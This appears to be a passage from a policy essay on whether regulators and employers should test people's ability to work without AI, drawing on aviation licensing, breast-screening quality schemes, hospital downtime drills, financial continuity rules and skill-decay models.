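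Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to approve most repairs for burst pipes, and decides that customers can wait no more than a day for approval. A serious test would measure how many claims staff could approve by hand without the system. The British rules suit AI better than DORA's do, because a firm that intends to fall back on its staff has to test that plan. But the insurer picks the scenarios, and it can avoid testing its staff by buying a second AI system as a backup. The FCA requires testing after material changes and otherwise "on a regular basis", with no fixed number of tests a year. It also accepts paper-based exercises, in which managers may discuss manual working without anyone trying it.

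Neither regime tests individual employees on the work that the technology normally does. If a claims team clears the backlog because two veterans remember the old procedure, the firm passes, but it may fail the next test after they retire.

### Computer downtime in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience of working by hand because their electronic records sometimes fail. Staff in Ireland's public health service worked with pen and paper for weeks after a ransomware attack shut down its computer systems in May 2021.

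The Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA, one of several overlapping sets of rules for American hospitals, requires them to have plans for backing up data, recovering it, and keeping critical processes going in an emergency. In January 2025, the US health department proposed requiring hospitals to test these plans at least every 12 months. Under the version it proposed to change, periodic testing was "addressable", meaning a hospital could document why testing was not reasonable for it and adopt an alternative.

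Hospitals that treat Medicare or Medicaid patients, which is nearly all of them, must also hold two emergency exercises a year, normally including a full-scale one. They plan these around the hazards in their own risk assessment, which can include floods as well as cyberattacks, so a hospital could meet the requirement for years without practising for a computer failure.

The Joint Commission accredits many American hospitals, and for many years its standards required a written plan for interruptions to information systems, staff training in the alternative procedures, and tests at intervals each hospital chose. The federal government also publishes the SAFER Guides, which are checklists for using electronic records safely. The 2016 edition of the guide on contingency planning recommended training clinicians to order and chart on paper, and holding unannounced downtime drills at least once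 a year. It warned that staff at hospitals with no long downtime in the past year might not know how to work on paper. Medicare requires hospitals to attest that they have assessed themselves against the guides, but does not require them to follow every recommendation.

Drills in which doctors chart on paper are the nearest thing outside transport and energy to regular practice without automation, but they concern the paperwork of care. A doctor in such a drill practises recording a diagnosis, and the drill may show nothing about whether she makes worse diagnoses without AI.

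A hospital may also have too few staff to manage without AI. If it cut its reading staff by 44 percent, to match the workload saved in the Swedish breast-screening trial, and then lost the AI, the remaining radiologists would have to read almost 80 percent more to keep up. A realistic downtime exercise would quickly reveal this shortage, which a test of individual skill would miss.

### AI in industrial control systems

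The clearest official warning about skill loss from AI concerns power stations, water treatment and other industrial plants. It appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, wrote the document with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

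The agencies warned that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI or other systems fail. They also warned that staff may defer to the AI and overlook safety information it misses, which can happen even when the system is running normally. Both warnings are plausible, but the agencies gave no measurements of skill loss.

The guidance's main suggestion on skills was to train teams to "maintain operational competencies alongside AI systems". In its example, workers check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and know what to do if the output is wrong. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed the same habit. The guidance doesn't specify how often staff should practise, what standard they should reach or who should judge them.

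The agencies gave more detailed advice about equipment. They said operators should make sure that any AI-enabled process can revert to "traditional automation or manual" control, set thresholds for when to stop relying on the AI, and include steps for bypassing or replacing it in their incident plans. Operators should also negotiate for the right to switch off AI features in the equipment they buy, and ask whether it can run without a constant internet connection. In many plants the older automation would take over, so staff would be like a pilot who loses the flight director but still has the autopilot. That is much safer than losing all automation, but it means an operator can follow the advice on failsafes without anyone controlling the process by hand.

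In the guidance, the agencies make the doubtful claim that human oversight of AI decisions also maintains human training, which they call critical in an emergency. Approving recommendations gives operators practice only at approving them, so Bainbridge's objection to monitoring applies here too. Oversight would maintain skills better if operators had to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's.

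The guidance has the same legal weight as the FAA's advice on hand-flying. Its disclaimer states that all actions taken under it are voluntary.

### State laws on frontier AI

American states have begun to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

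Both laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

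Neither law requires a hospital, bank or utility that merely uses such a model to train its staff, plan for an outage or test how well employees work without the model. An ordinary outage would not count as a reportable safety incident, so the laws will not produce a record of how often users lose access either. It is reasonable not to make developers responsible for this preparation, because a developer cannot know whether a customer's employees could manage without its product.

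Some other state laws protect a human role in decisions. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide, and must be competent to evaluate the clinical issue. That competence requirement is closer to the individual duty than anything in SB 53, but the law does not require testing how the professional decides without the AI's recommendation.

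### Which duties exist where

| Rule | Oversight of AI | Continuity without the system | Unaided work by a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No general duty | No |
| DORA | No specific duty | Yes, with tests at least yearly; manual working optional | No |
| UK financial rules | No specific duty | Yes, with regular tests; manual working optional | No |
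| US hospital rules | No specific duty | Yes, usually including paper procedures | No |
| CISA guidance | Recommended | Recommended, including manual control or older automation | Training recommended, but no test |
| California and New York frontier laws | No duty on users | No duty on users | No |

None of these rules makes the use of AI a reason to require a named person to prove they can do the work unaided. Where regulators do require such proof, they introduced the requirement because of older automation or particular accidents, and it would apply in the same way if the automation were AI. Many professions, including medicine, also test people without AI before they qualify. Those examinations show only that a person once had the skill, and the same is true of shipping's rules on celestial navigation.

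A European bank that uses AI to score loan applications will have to assign competent overseers under the AI Act, and must already test its continuity plans under DORA. It could do both properly by training overseers and keeping a second scoring system on standby, even if none of its staff could assess a loan application without AI.

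## How could fallback competence be tested in work that uses AI?

The testing of airline captains relies on seven elements, including a defined task and the power to remove someone from duty. Work that uses AI has some of these elements, varying by job. Breast-screening services already have most of them. Banks that screen payments for fraud and companies that maintain software have fewer, and for fraud screening it is hard even to define what the task would be without AI.

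### The English test for mammogram readers

In England two readers examine every woman's mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether to call her back for more tests. The readers are radiologists, other specialist doctors, or radiographers with advanced training. *Breast screening*, government guidance updated in March 2024, sets a minimum of 5,000 cases a year for each reader. This is a minimum amount of practice, like the shifts that reactor operators must work.

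Readers must also take part in an external quality assurance scheme called PERFORMS. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe its tests in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, a collection of conference abstracts. Twice a year, readers receive 60 cases that include normal breasts, harmless abnormalities and difficult cancers. Roughly a third of the cases are cancers, compared with about one in a hundred in ordinary screening. The organisers know the right answer to each case, usually from a biopsy or later screening.

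The organisers of PERFORMS send the images to the reader's own hospital, where staff load them on the workstation the reader uses every day. The reader enters findings in a web application. This serves the same purpose as a simulator but is closer to real work, because each case is a real patient's X-ray.

At first the scheme's organisers could only invite readers to take part, on professional advice. Public Health England later made participation compulsory. A poor result still has milder consequences than it does for pilots, because a reader with a bad score faces a review and possibly retraining, whereas a captain who fails a check stops flying. The director of breast screening at each service is accountable for its quality and, under the *breast screening best practice guidance on leading a breast screening service*, must deal with concerns about individuals and escalate them. *Guidance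 for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* says readers should discuss their reading data at an annual appraisal, and national training centres offer individual tuition to radiologists with a specific problem.

The test does measure something that comes with experience. Chen (2016), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, found that 59 new readers detected 72 percent of the cancers, while 726 experienced readers detected 86 percent on the same cases.

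PERFORMS scores seem to predict everyday work only weakly. Among 452 English readers between 2013 and 2016, the correlation between cancer detection in the test and at work was 0.18, so test scores accounted for about 3 percent of the variation at work. The 56 readers who had scored far below their peers on at least one test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women at work, and the others found 7.9. Chen, James and colleagues wrote that PERFORMS accurately reflects real-life reading, but these figures support a weaker claim. The test picks out a group that is somewhat worse on average, but it is a poor way to rank individuals. Aviation has no comparable figures on how well test results predict everyday work.

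PERFORMS would become a test of fallback competence if software replaced one of the two readers, though it was not designed with AI in mind. That replacement would also make the 5,000-case minimum harder to meet. If AI cut the work by 44 percent, as in the Swedish trial, a reader would need to read almost 9,000 cases a year now to stay above the minimum.

### What is the task without the AI?

Without AI, a mammogram reader looks at the same images and answers the same question, but does not see the software's marks.

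Fraud screening is different because people have never done the software's part of the work. The software scores each payment within moments and holds the suspicious ones for analysts to examine. If a bank handles a million payments a day and an analyst needs two minutes for each, checking them all would take more than 4,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The realistic fallback is a set of simple rules, such as holding every large payment to a new recipient, with analysts judging the payments the rules catch.

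A bank would therefore have to test whether an analyst can judge a held payment from the customer's history without seeing the software's score, and whether the fraud team can choose sensible rules quickly when the scoring fails. The second test involves a team decision under time pressure, so it is closer to restoring a power grid than to flying an approach.

Software maintenance is too broad to test as a single skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, discuss an organisation whose staff review changes to its software while an automated service does much of the detailed checking. If that service fails, work can continue unchecked, because flawed code will often still run. They propose that the organisation start with a specific error it must catch, then ask what evidence would remain without the service and whether its staff's skill would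 last until help arrived. A test of whether staff can maintain the payroll system might become a test of whether they can spot a change that lets one employee see another's salary.

The tester also has to decide which tools to allow. An engineer without an AI assistant may still have automated tests, documentation and a search engine, and some search engines now display AI-written answers. Testers of pilots face the same choice with the flight director.

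### Who would take the test?

England's screening database gives each mammogram reader a personal code, so a screening service can match results to readers. Fraud analysts are also easy to identify, but they generally hold no personal licence. Their employer could test them and move those who failed to other work, but an analyst who failed at one bank could soon be doing the same job at another.

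Software teams usually record who approved each change, but an approval doesn't show that the person understood it. Past work is also becoming less useful as evidence of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people build skill with AI, points out that practice histories, portfolios and assessment results are now produced with AI tools. It asks whether evaluations that prohibit AI can measure what those records don't show. A company could name two or three people for each critical system and test only them, which would be much cheaper than testing every engineer.

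### Why real work is a poor test

The simplest approach would be to skip the test and monitor people's results at work, but it could take many cases to confirm a decline like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, where detection without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent of examinations.

The usual formula for the number of examinations needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

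Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With the Polish rates, 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036 gives about 820 examinations before and 820 after.

The 19 doctors together performed 795 examinations in one period and 648 in the other, so even the whole group fell short of the 820 needed in each. Each doctor averaged 42 examinations in the first three months. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to reach 820, and nearly ten to do so for both periods. Budzyń and colleagues warned that they had too few procedures per doctor to judge individuals reliably.

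The Norwegian trial shows that an individual's figures can be misleading. Pedersen and colleagues list one experienced doctor whose detection rate fell from 36.1 percent of 216 examinations to 28.5 percent of 260. That is a bigger fall than the Polish average, but a change at least as large would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time, so one such result among the trial's 13 doctors is unremarkable.

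Comparing doctors with a fixed standard, instead of their own past results, would cut the number roughly in half, to 420. But the six experienced Norwegians started with rates from 11.6 to 37.3 percent, and some of them would probably fail a single pass mark because their patients were healthier.

### Cases with known answers

Real examinations are inefficient tests because many patients have nothing to find and nobody knows which ones, whereas the examiner of a test set knows which cases contain a growth. If a doctor used to spot a growth in 90 percent of the patients who had one, a fall proportional to the Polish one would reduce this to 71 percent. Detecting that change takes about 65 known cases in each test, compared with 820 real examinations. If the doctor started at 80 percent, it takes about 110 known cases.

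The set also needs cases with no growth, because otherwise a doctor could pass by reporting one every time. Recorded video could test whether a doctor recognises a growth, but not whether the doctor can steer the camera well enough to bring it into view.

One test set is still too small to decide anyone's career. It takes about 57 cancers to distinguish a mammogram reader who detects 72 percent of them, the average for newcomers, from one who detects 86 percent, the average for experienced readers. That is about three PERFORMS sets, or 18 months of testing. A reader would need more than a year of ordinary work to see that many cancers, and the service would not learn of some missed cancers until years later. It makes sense that a poor score first leads to a review.

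Banks have plenty of cases for testing analysts, because customers eventually report many frauds. Customer reports are less reliable than biopsies, since some victims never notice the fraud and some customers dispute payments they really made. Criminals also change their methods, so a bank would have to update the test cases often.

A software company can copy its real system exactly, which aircraft simulator makers cannot do. It can plant faults in the copy, or restore a version that contained a fault its engineers have since fixed. Engineers may remember old faults, and planted faults tend to be neater than accidental ones, so a good test would use both.

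The same cases can also test the AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested software as an independent reader on ten PERFORMS sets, a total of 600 cases, that British readers had already read. The software company Lunit funded the research but had no part in producing it. A service that did this with its own software would know how much accuracy it could lose in an outage.

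### Where to set the pass mark

If a test sets a pass mark only for detecting errors, people can pass it by flagging more work as faulty. In an illustrative model by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker lets its people's skills decline, and they catch only 21.5 percent of errors when the checker first fails. If they flag 20 percent of sound work as faulty instead of 5 percent, they catch 50.6 percent without being any more skilled. A test must therefore also limit false alarms, which can mean healthy women called back for tests after a mammogram or customers wrongly flagged for fraud who can't pay their rent.

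In October 2021, when readers were recalling more and more healthy women, the PERFORMS organisers tried to address these false alarms by sending out an optional set about features that need no further investigation. Chen, James and colleagues compared the results of the 317 readers who took the tests before and after it, and found a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

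The pass mark also has to allow for skill fade before the next test. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, so an organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout must start at about 1.37. Those rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for fraud analysts or programmers. But the example shows that a person who only just passes will probably fall below the standard long before the next test.

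A test without AI also can't show whether people defer to wrong output, so it needs a second part in which the AI is on and some of its output is deliberately false. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes trials that introduce controlled AI errors, then record whether users detect them and how long it takes to restore acceptable performance. Dratsch and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with radiologists. A service could add wrong marks to a few images in a test set at little extra cost.

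Set against aviation's list, the three kinds of work look like this:

| Element | Breast screening in England | Fraud screening | Software maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task | Yes, the same images without AI | Partly: judging held payments is clear, choosing emergency rules is not | Only after the company names specific errors |
| Named person | Yes | Employees, usually without a licence | Possible for critical systems |
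| Substitute for a simulator | PERFORMS cases | Past payments with known outcomes | A copy of the system with faults in it |
| Pass standard | Comparison with other readers | None in common use | None in common use |
| Examiner | The scheme's organisers | The employer, if anyone | The employer, if anyone |
| Interval | Twice a year | None | None |
| Removal from duty | The service decides after review | Employer's choice | Employer's choice |

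### What testing would cost

The yearly cost of a testing scheme is roughly:

cost = people × hours per person × cost of an hour + equipment and test material

Chen's 2016 comparison covered 785 breast-screening readers, and each reader now gets two sets of 60 cases a year. Other published figures are harder to find, but if a reader needs two minutes per case, or four hours a year, and an hour of their time costs £60, the readers' time would cost about £188,000 a year, or £240 each. Equipment adds little because the hospitals already own the workstations. The organisers must also collect and check cases and run the website, but even if that cost £500,000 a year, the total would be under £900 per reader.

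Keeping people in practice takes far more work than testing them. A hypothetical screening service that sees 45,000 women a year, with two readings for each, would do 90,000 readings, enough for 18 readers at the 5,000-case minimum. If AI cut that by 44 percent, the service would save 39,600 readings a year. Testing all 18 readers would take 2,160. To keep everyone at 5,000 unaided readings, the service would have to give up the entire saving, which is about 18 times the work of testing, whatever the hourly wage and reading speed.

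In Gan and Gan's model, the better an automated checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working. An organisation that weighs the costs sensibly may therefore still choose to let that skill lapse.

### Enough people to do the work

If the service reduces its staff to match the smaller workload, it needs only ten readers. All ten might do very well on PERFORMS, since each still reads 5,000 cases a year. But if the AI stopped working, they would have to read 90,000 cases a year between them instead of 50,400.

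For a few hours or days this hardly matters, because mammograms can be read later. Under the English guidance, women should get their results within two weeks of screening. If the ten readers kept to their normal pace, the queue would grow until, after about two and a half weeks, a newly screened woman would wait two weeks for the reading alone. An interruption as long as the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 would be just long enough to breach the standard. Overtime would delay this, though tired readers probably miss more cancers.

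A shortage may also be limited to one role. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 60 percent and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32 percent, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. In breast screening, the equivalent might be a shortage of the experienced readers who settle disagreements, which a count of all qualified readers would not reveal.

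*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which covers firms that depend on AI, says a fallback that exists on paper but has no resources is not a control. It also says human oversight counts only if the people are available, still competent without the AI and practised often enough. Both this paper and *The Law of Stop* (2026), on legal powers to halt AI systems, find that existing continuity rules do not require a fallback that meets these conditions.

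A drill for the whole organisation would be a better check. A screening service could have its staff read images without AI for a week while the software ran unseen, and release the software's findings at the end of each day so that no woman missed out on them. Managers would see how fast the queue grew and how many cases went to a third reader. They could also mix in a few cases with known answers to see whether accuracy dropped as the readers got busier, which a test taken without time pressure does not measure.

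A bank could replay a past day's payments through its emergency rules and have analysts work through the held ones at the speed they originally arrived, since it cannot safely switch off its fraud screening for a week. The bank would learn how much fraud would have got through and how many honest customers would have been kept waiting. A software company could put a fault into a copy of an important system and ask whoever is on duty to repair it without AI. Testing whoever is on duty would also show whether the company can cope when the only engineer who understands the system is away.

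## Who could require such tests, and should they?

A breast-screening service could start testing its readers without AI at any time. Requiring every service to do so, and attaching consequences to the results, takes legal authority over the readers or their employers. Aviation regulators have that authority over both pilots and airlines, partly because of a treaty.

### How aviation got its powers

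Fifty-two countries signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944, and it now has 193 parties. Article 32, as printed in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), requires the crew of an aircraft on an international flight to hold licences that the aircraft's home country has issued or accepted. Article 33 requires other countries to recognise those licences if the home country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

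ICAO cannot force a government to adopt its standards. A country that finds one impracticable may depart from it under Article 38, as long as it notifies ICAO immediately. But if its licensing requirements fall below the minimum, other countries no longer have to accept its pilots, and its airlines could lose their international routes. Governments therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to test pilots. ICAO describes the licensing examination as a regular test of fitness and performance.

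Each government also needs an authority that can act against individuals. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code allows the FAA to re-examine any pilot at any time, although since 2018 it has had to give the pilot a reasonable, detailed basis for doing so. The FAA can then suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate if safety and the public interest require it. It also certifies aircraft designs and airlines, so one agency has authority over pilots, their aircraft and their employers.

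Pilots can normally answer the charges before the FAA acts. They can also appeal to the NTSB, and the appeal usually puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can ground a pilot at once. The pilot then has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and the NTSB has five days to rule on that question and 60 days to decide the appeal. Any test that can end a career needs similar safeguards, but most employers who might test how well their staff work without AI have nothing like them.

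Most work with AI also lacks the pressure that countries can put on each other in aviation by refusing to recognise pilots' licences. A Polish bank does not need France to recognise its fraud analysts, so France could not use such a refusal to press Poland to test them. A country that introduced tests on its own would bear the cost while its competitors did not.

### Who has power over work that uses AI?

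Licensing bodies can reach only a minority of workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, about one in five employed Americans held a government licence:

| Occupation group | Employed (millions) | Share with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 10.4 | 71.3% |
| Legal | 1.9 | 59.8% |
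| Education, training and library | 9.5 | 48.3% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.2 | 17.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.4 | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.7 | 6.4% |
| All occupations | 163.5 | 21.6% |

The figures count anyone who holds a licence, so the share who need one for their present job is probably a little lower. A 2015 survey for the European Commission found a similar share, about 22 percent, across the EU, which then included Britain.

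A licensing body could test most American doctors and lawyers, but about 6.3 million of the 6.7 million people in computing and mathematical jobs have no licence. In that group, 6.9 percent hold a certification from a private body instead. The private body could add a test, but someone who failed could legally keep working.

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and mostly renew their licences on the basis of continuing education. Federal agencies usually regulate organisations instead. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has no general power over how doctors practise, but mammography is a partial exception. Under federal law, a clinic needs a certificate to perform mammograms, and the doctors who interpret them must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months. That is about a tenth of the English minimum, and none of the reading has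 to be done without AI. Still, the rule shows that a federal agency can require a minimum amount of practice from individual doctors by controlling the clinics they work for.

National governments license professions in the EU. A 2005 directive makes them recognise each other's doctors and nurses if their training meets common minimum standards, which resembles Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. But the directive covers initial training and doesn't require anyone to repeat a test. Since 2018, EU law has required governments to show that any new professional requirement is proportionate. A government could probably justify an unaided test for radiologists more easily than one for recruiters.

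Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the authorities enforcing it will be able to fine a deployer that assigns unsuitable people to oversee such a system, but they cannot withdraw anyone's right to practise. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the Act requires a human to be present without specifying the conditions for that person's competence. This is slightly unfair, because Article 26 does require competence, although it sets no test for it. The European Commission could publish guidelines saying that an overseer who must take over a task has to be able to do it unaided. That would be quicker than passing a new law, although guidelines do not bind the courts.

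Britain has no general AI regulator and relies on sector regulators. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, has the closest equivalent to the FAA's power of re-examination. It can order an assessment of a doctor's performance, including a test of competence, and an independent tribunal can then suspend the doctor or strike them off. The Council normally uses this power after concerns about a particular doctor. Doctors otherwise renew their licences about every five years, based mainly on annual appraisals.

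British financial firms must certify each year that staff in certain roles are fit for them, which includes being competent. Regulators could make an unaided test part of this certification for some roles. However, most fraud analysts probably fall outside the scheme, and in 2025 the Treasury proposed loosening it.

Legislatures could fill these gaps. They would have to decide whether to create new powers over everyone who works with AI or add a duty to existing powers.

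### Four ways to impose the tests

| Design | Who would enforce it | Who it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| One cross-sector law | A new agency or labour inspectors | Anyone who works with AI |
| A common template | Existing regulators and licensing bodies | Licensed staff and regulated firms |
| A duty on critical services | Regulators of energy, health, transport and finance | Staff whose work cannot stop |
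| Conditions for insurance or contracts | Insurers and public buyers | Firms that want the cover or the contract |

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, come closest to proposing a cross-sector rule. They are electrical engineers in South Korea, and they suggest making people do 20 percent of their tasks without AI, the equivalent of one working day in five. They derive the figure from a model in which skill grows with practice and fades as people delegate more:

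dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work delegated to AI. The learning rate is α and the forgetting rate is β. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets a person with almost no skill relearn very slowly. In the simulation, the 20 percent rule preserves 92 percent more skill than the baseline.

The equation also shows why requiring a single percentage is risky. If people delegate everything the law allows, D is 0.8, and skill settles at about 1 − 4β/α when ε is small enough to ignore. The rule therefore works only where people learn more than four times as fast as they forget. Park and colleagues fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries and estimated α at 0.013 and β at 0.004, a ratio of just over three. At that ratio, skill would fall to about 4 percent of its maximum despite the mandatory practice. Their more encouraging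 result comes from a simulation with other settings, including AI that can do only about 70 percent of tasks.

The estimates are also weak. Park and colleagues treat the Polish fall in adenoma detection as entirely the result of skill loss, and they acknowledge that fitting one parameter to one result per field leaves no data to test the model. The evidence from mathematics scores depends on countries' internet use, which rose alongside many other changes. A legislature should not put 20 percent, or any other share, into law on this basis.

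Research on how people might lose control of AI offers another argument for a broad law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence, without a sudden takeover, as machines outcompete them at almost everything society needs. It argues that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. If that is right, a rule limited to pilots, doctors and grid operators would protect only a few of the functions at risk.

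Fallback tests would be a small part of any answer. They would not keep people in charge, because a company whose staff passed every test would still use AI if it were cheaper. They would make it easier to withdraw an AI system that nobody trusted any more, because someone could do at least the essential work. That benefit is a reason to decide which work is essential, but not to test everyone.

A common template would leave that decision to existing regulators, much as ICAO leaves the details of pilot testing to governments. Gan and Gan offer the most complete version, adapted from the rules for reactor operators. An organisation would set a minimum amount of unaided checking, test its checkers periodically on cases with independently established answers, and supervise anyone who fell below the minimum until they were ready to work alone again. The minimum would be based on the share of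 errors people must be able to catch, not on a number of shifts as in the reactor rules. Gan and Gan present this as a way to assess an organisation's claims, not as a certification standard, so a regulator would have to add a pass mark and consequences.

Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital have already proposed something similar for medicine, working with Lufthansa's Flight Safety Department on recommendations for clinicians who use AI (Ophthalmology Times, *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians*, 2026). Their paper appeared in npj Digital Medicine in January 2026 (Eyesmart, *Is AI Making Eyecare Professionals Worse at Their Jobs?*, 2026). They want hospitals to measure how clinicians perform without AI, set a minimum amount of unaided practice and keep monitoring for over-reliance (Eye News, *Using medical AI as autopilot risks deskilling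 of clinicians*). They also want trainees to learn to reason independently before they work with AI.

Organisations can easily drop the unaided test when they put a template into practice. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes a requirement to limit over-reliance and deskilling. Its measures include clear guidance on when to question AI output, training on what AI and people can and cannot do, and periodic reviews of how much staff rely on the system. An organisation could follow these measures conscientiously and still not know whether its staff could work without AI.

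Limiting the duty to critical services would reduce the cost and focus on the most serious harm. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* recommends scheduled unaided practice in clinical settings and, in defence and aerospace, regular rotations in which operators work without algorithmic support. The results of these rotations would be reported alongside the state of the equipment as a measure of readiness. EU cybersecurity rules already require organisations classed as essential or important, in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water, to plan for business continuity. Legislators could add a test of manual working to that duty.

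A critical organisation can still have many tasks that do not need human backup. Gan and Gan list four situations in which the human reserve can be small or unnecessary: a second checking system is good enough, the decision can safely wait, the service can be suspended, or independent experts can arrive in time. By these criteria, routine mammograms would usually need little or no reserve during a short outage, but emergency stroke scans might need a larger one, because the patient cannot wait for the software to come back. Breast screening is one of the easiest places to run the test, so a regulator that started where tests already exist would probably start with the wrong tasks.

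Insurers and public buyers could require such tests without a new law, even for workers who hold no licence, such as programmers and fraud analysts. Aviation insurers already commonly require private owners of jets and turboprops to take simulator training every year. American hospitals must hold emergency exercises as a condition of treating Medicare patients. A government department could require the company maintaining its benefits system to show that named engineers can repair it without AI.

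The closest argument in the recent literature comes from an economic model by Bauer (2026). As Gan and Gan summarise it, experts who keep their fallback skill can use it, together with liability for their mistakes, to signal competence to customers. But insurers care about the losses they cover, and they have little claims history on AI outages. They might find it simpler to exclude AI failures from the policy than to test a client's staff.

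Of these designs, having existing regulators apply the template looks the most workable for licensed professions, if each regulator limits it to tasks that cannot stop. It needs the fewest new powers, and regulators know the work. It would not cover unlicensed staff, such as the engineers who maintain a hospital's software, so lawmakers would still need to reach them by placing a duty on their employers or using public contracts.

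### The cost in output and harm to patients

Keeping staff in practice uses up part of the time that AI saves, and Gan and Gan's model illustrates the trade-off. Over a long period that includes interruptions, the organisation with the best automated checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses more, at 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. On those figures, letting skills lapse can be a sensible choice.

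Whether a regulator should require such tests depends on who bears the harm from errors. In the same model, suppose a regulator requires staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. For an organisation that bears all the harm from its mistakes, this adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the best one. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm has much less reason to keep its staff in practice. With the middling checker, its staff catch 23 percent of errors when an interruption begins, compared with 50 percent if it bore all the harm. The numbers are illustrative, but requirements seem to make most sense where customers or patients bear most of the harm from a failure.

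Practice can also hurt people if it means turning off a better tool. If a service that screens 45,000 women a year read a fifth of their mammograms without AI, and so lost the detection gain seen in the Swedish trial, it would miss about 13 more cancers a year. No ethics committee should accept that for the sake of practice.

Doctors can practise on old cases, or give their own answer before they see the AI's. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* recommends the second approach for clinical software. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital gets a record of what the doctor would have decided alone. This approach saves less time, because the doctor has to look properly at every case. It also works badly for colonoscopy, where the doctor searches in real time. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that a 2023 trial found no detection benefit from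 AI for colonoscopy. That makes it less certain that turning the software off during the procedure would harm patients.

### Obsolete skills and weak evidence

Some skills are not worth keeping. People gave up many kinds of manual calculation without much harm, and Park and colleagues' own model puts calculators in the safe range. A professional body might also defend an old skill because its members have it and newcomers don't. Regulators should therefore review each test every few years and drop it when one of Gan and Gan's four alternatives becomes reliable.

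A mistake in the other direction may be harder to correct, though the US Naval Academy did bring back celestial navigation. The Brookings commentary *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) argues that policy should protect the supply of expertise now, because rebuilding it will cost more once the people who have it are gone. Park and colleagues go further, predicting that people who lose nearly all their skill would take impractically long to recover it, but this follows largely from the tiny value they chose for ε. Beginners with no skill become competent doctors every year, as long as someone can teach them.

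*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* makes the most direct case against acting now. It lists the evidence for acting as one contested field study of colonoscopy, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings, and notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way. This assessment is fair for experienced professionals but less so for learners.

The evidence is too weak to justify removing people from their jobs for failing a new test, but that is a poor reason not to test them, since the missing evidence is largely about how people perform without AI. A regulator could require organisations in critical sectors to measure unaided performance before they introduce AI and at intervals afterwards, and to report the results anonymously, with no pass mark for several years. This would also avoid the FAA's mistake of encouraging practice without collecting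 data on whether pilots were practising.

### Ritual tests and training in supervision

Tests can turn into paperwork. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), checks under the AI Act will probably range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might ask whether staff know that they tend to trust AI too much, or whether the system has a stop button. A company could tick every box without anyone having caught an error. Experiments would be more informative, but they require expertise in research methods that many companies and regulators lack.

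Aviation has this problem too, because pilots rehearse the manoeuvres they know will be tested. The NRC's limits on reusing test items are a better model. A regulator can also compare test results with performance in unannounced drills. If nearly everyone passes every year but staff still struggle in the drills, the test has become a formality, and the regulator should change or abolish it.

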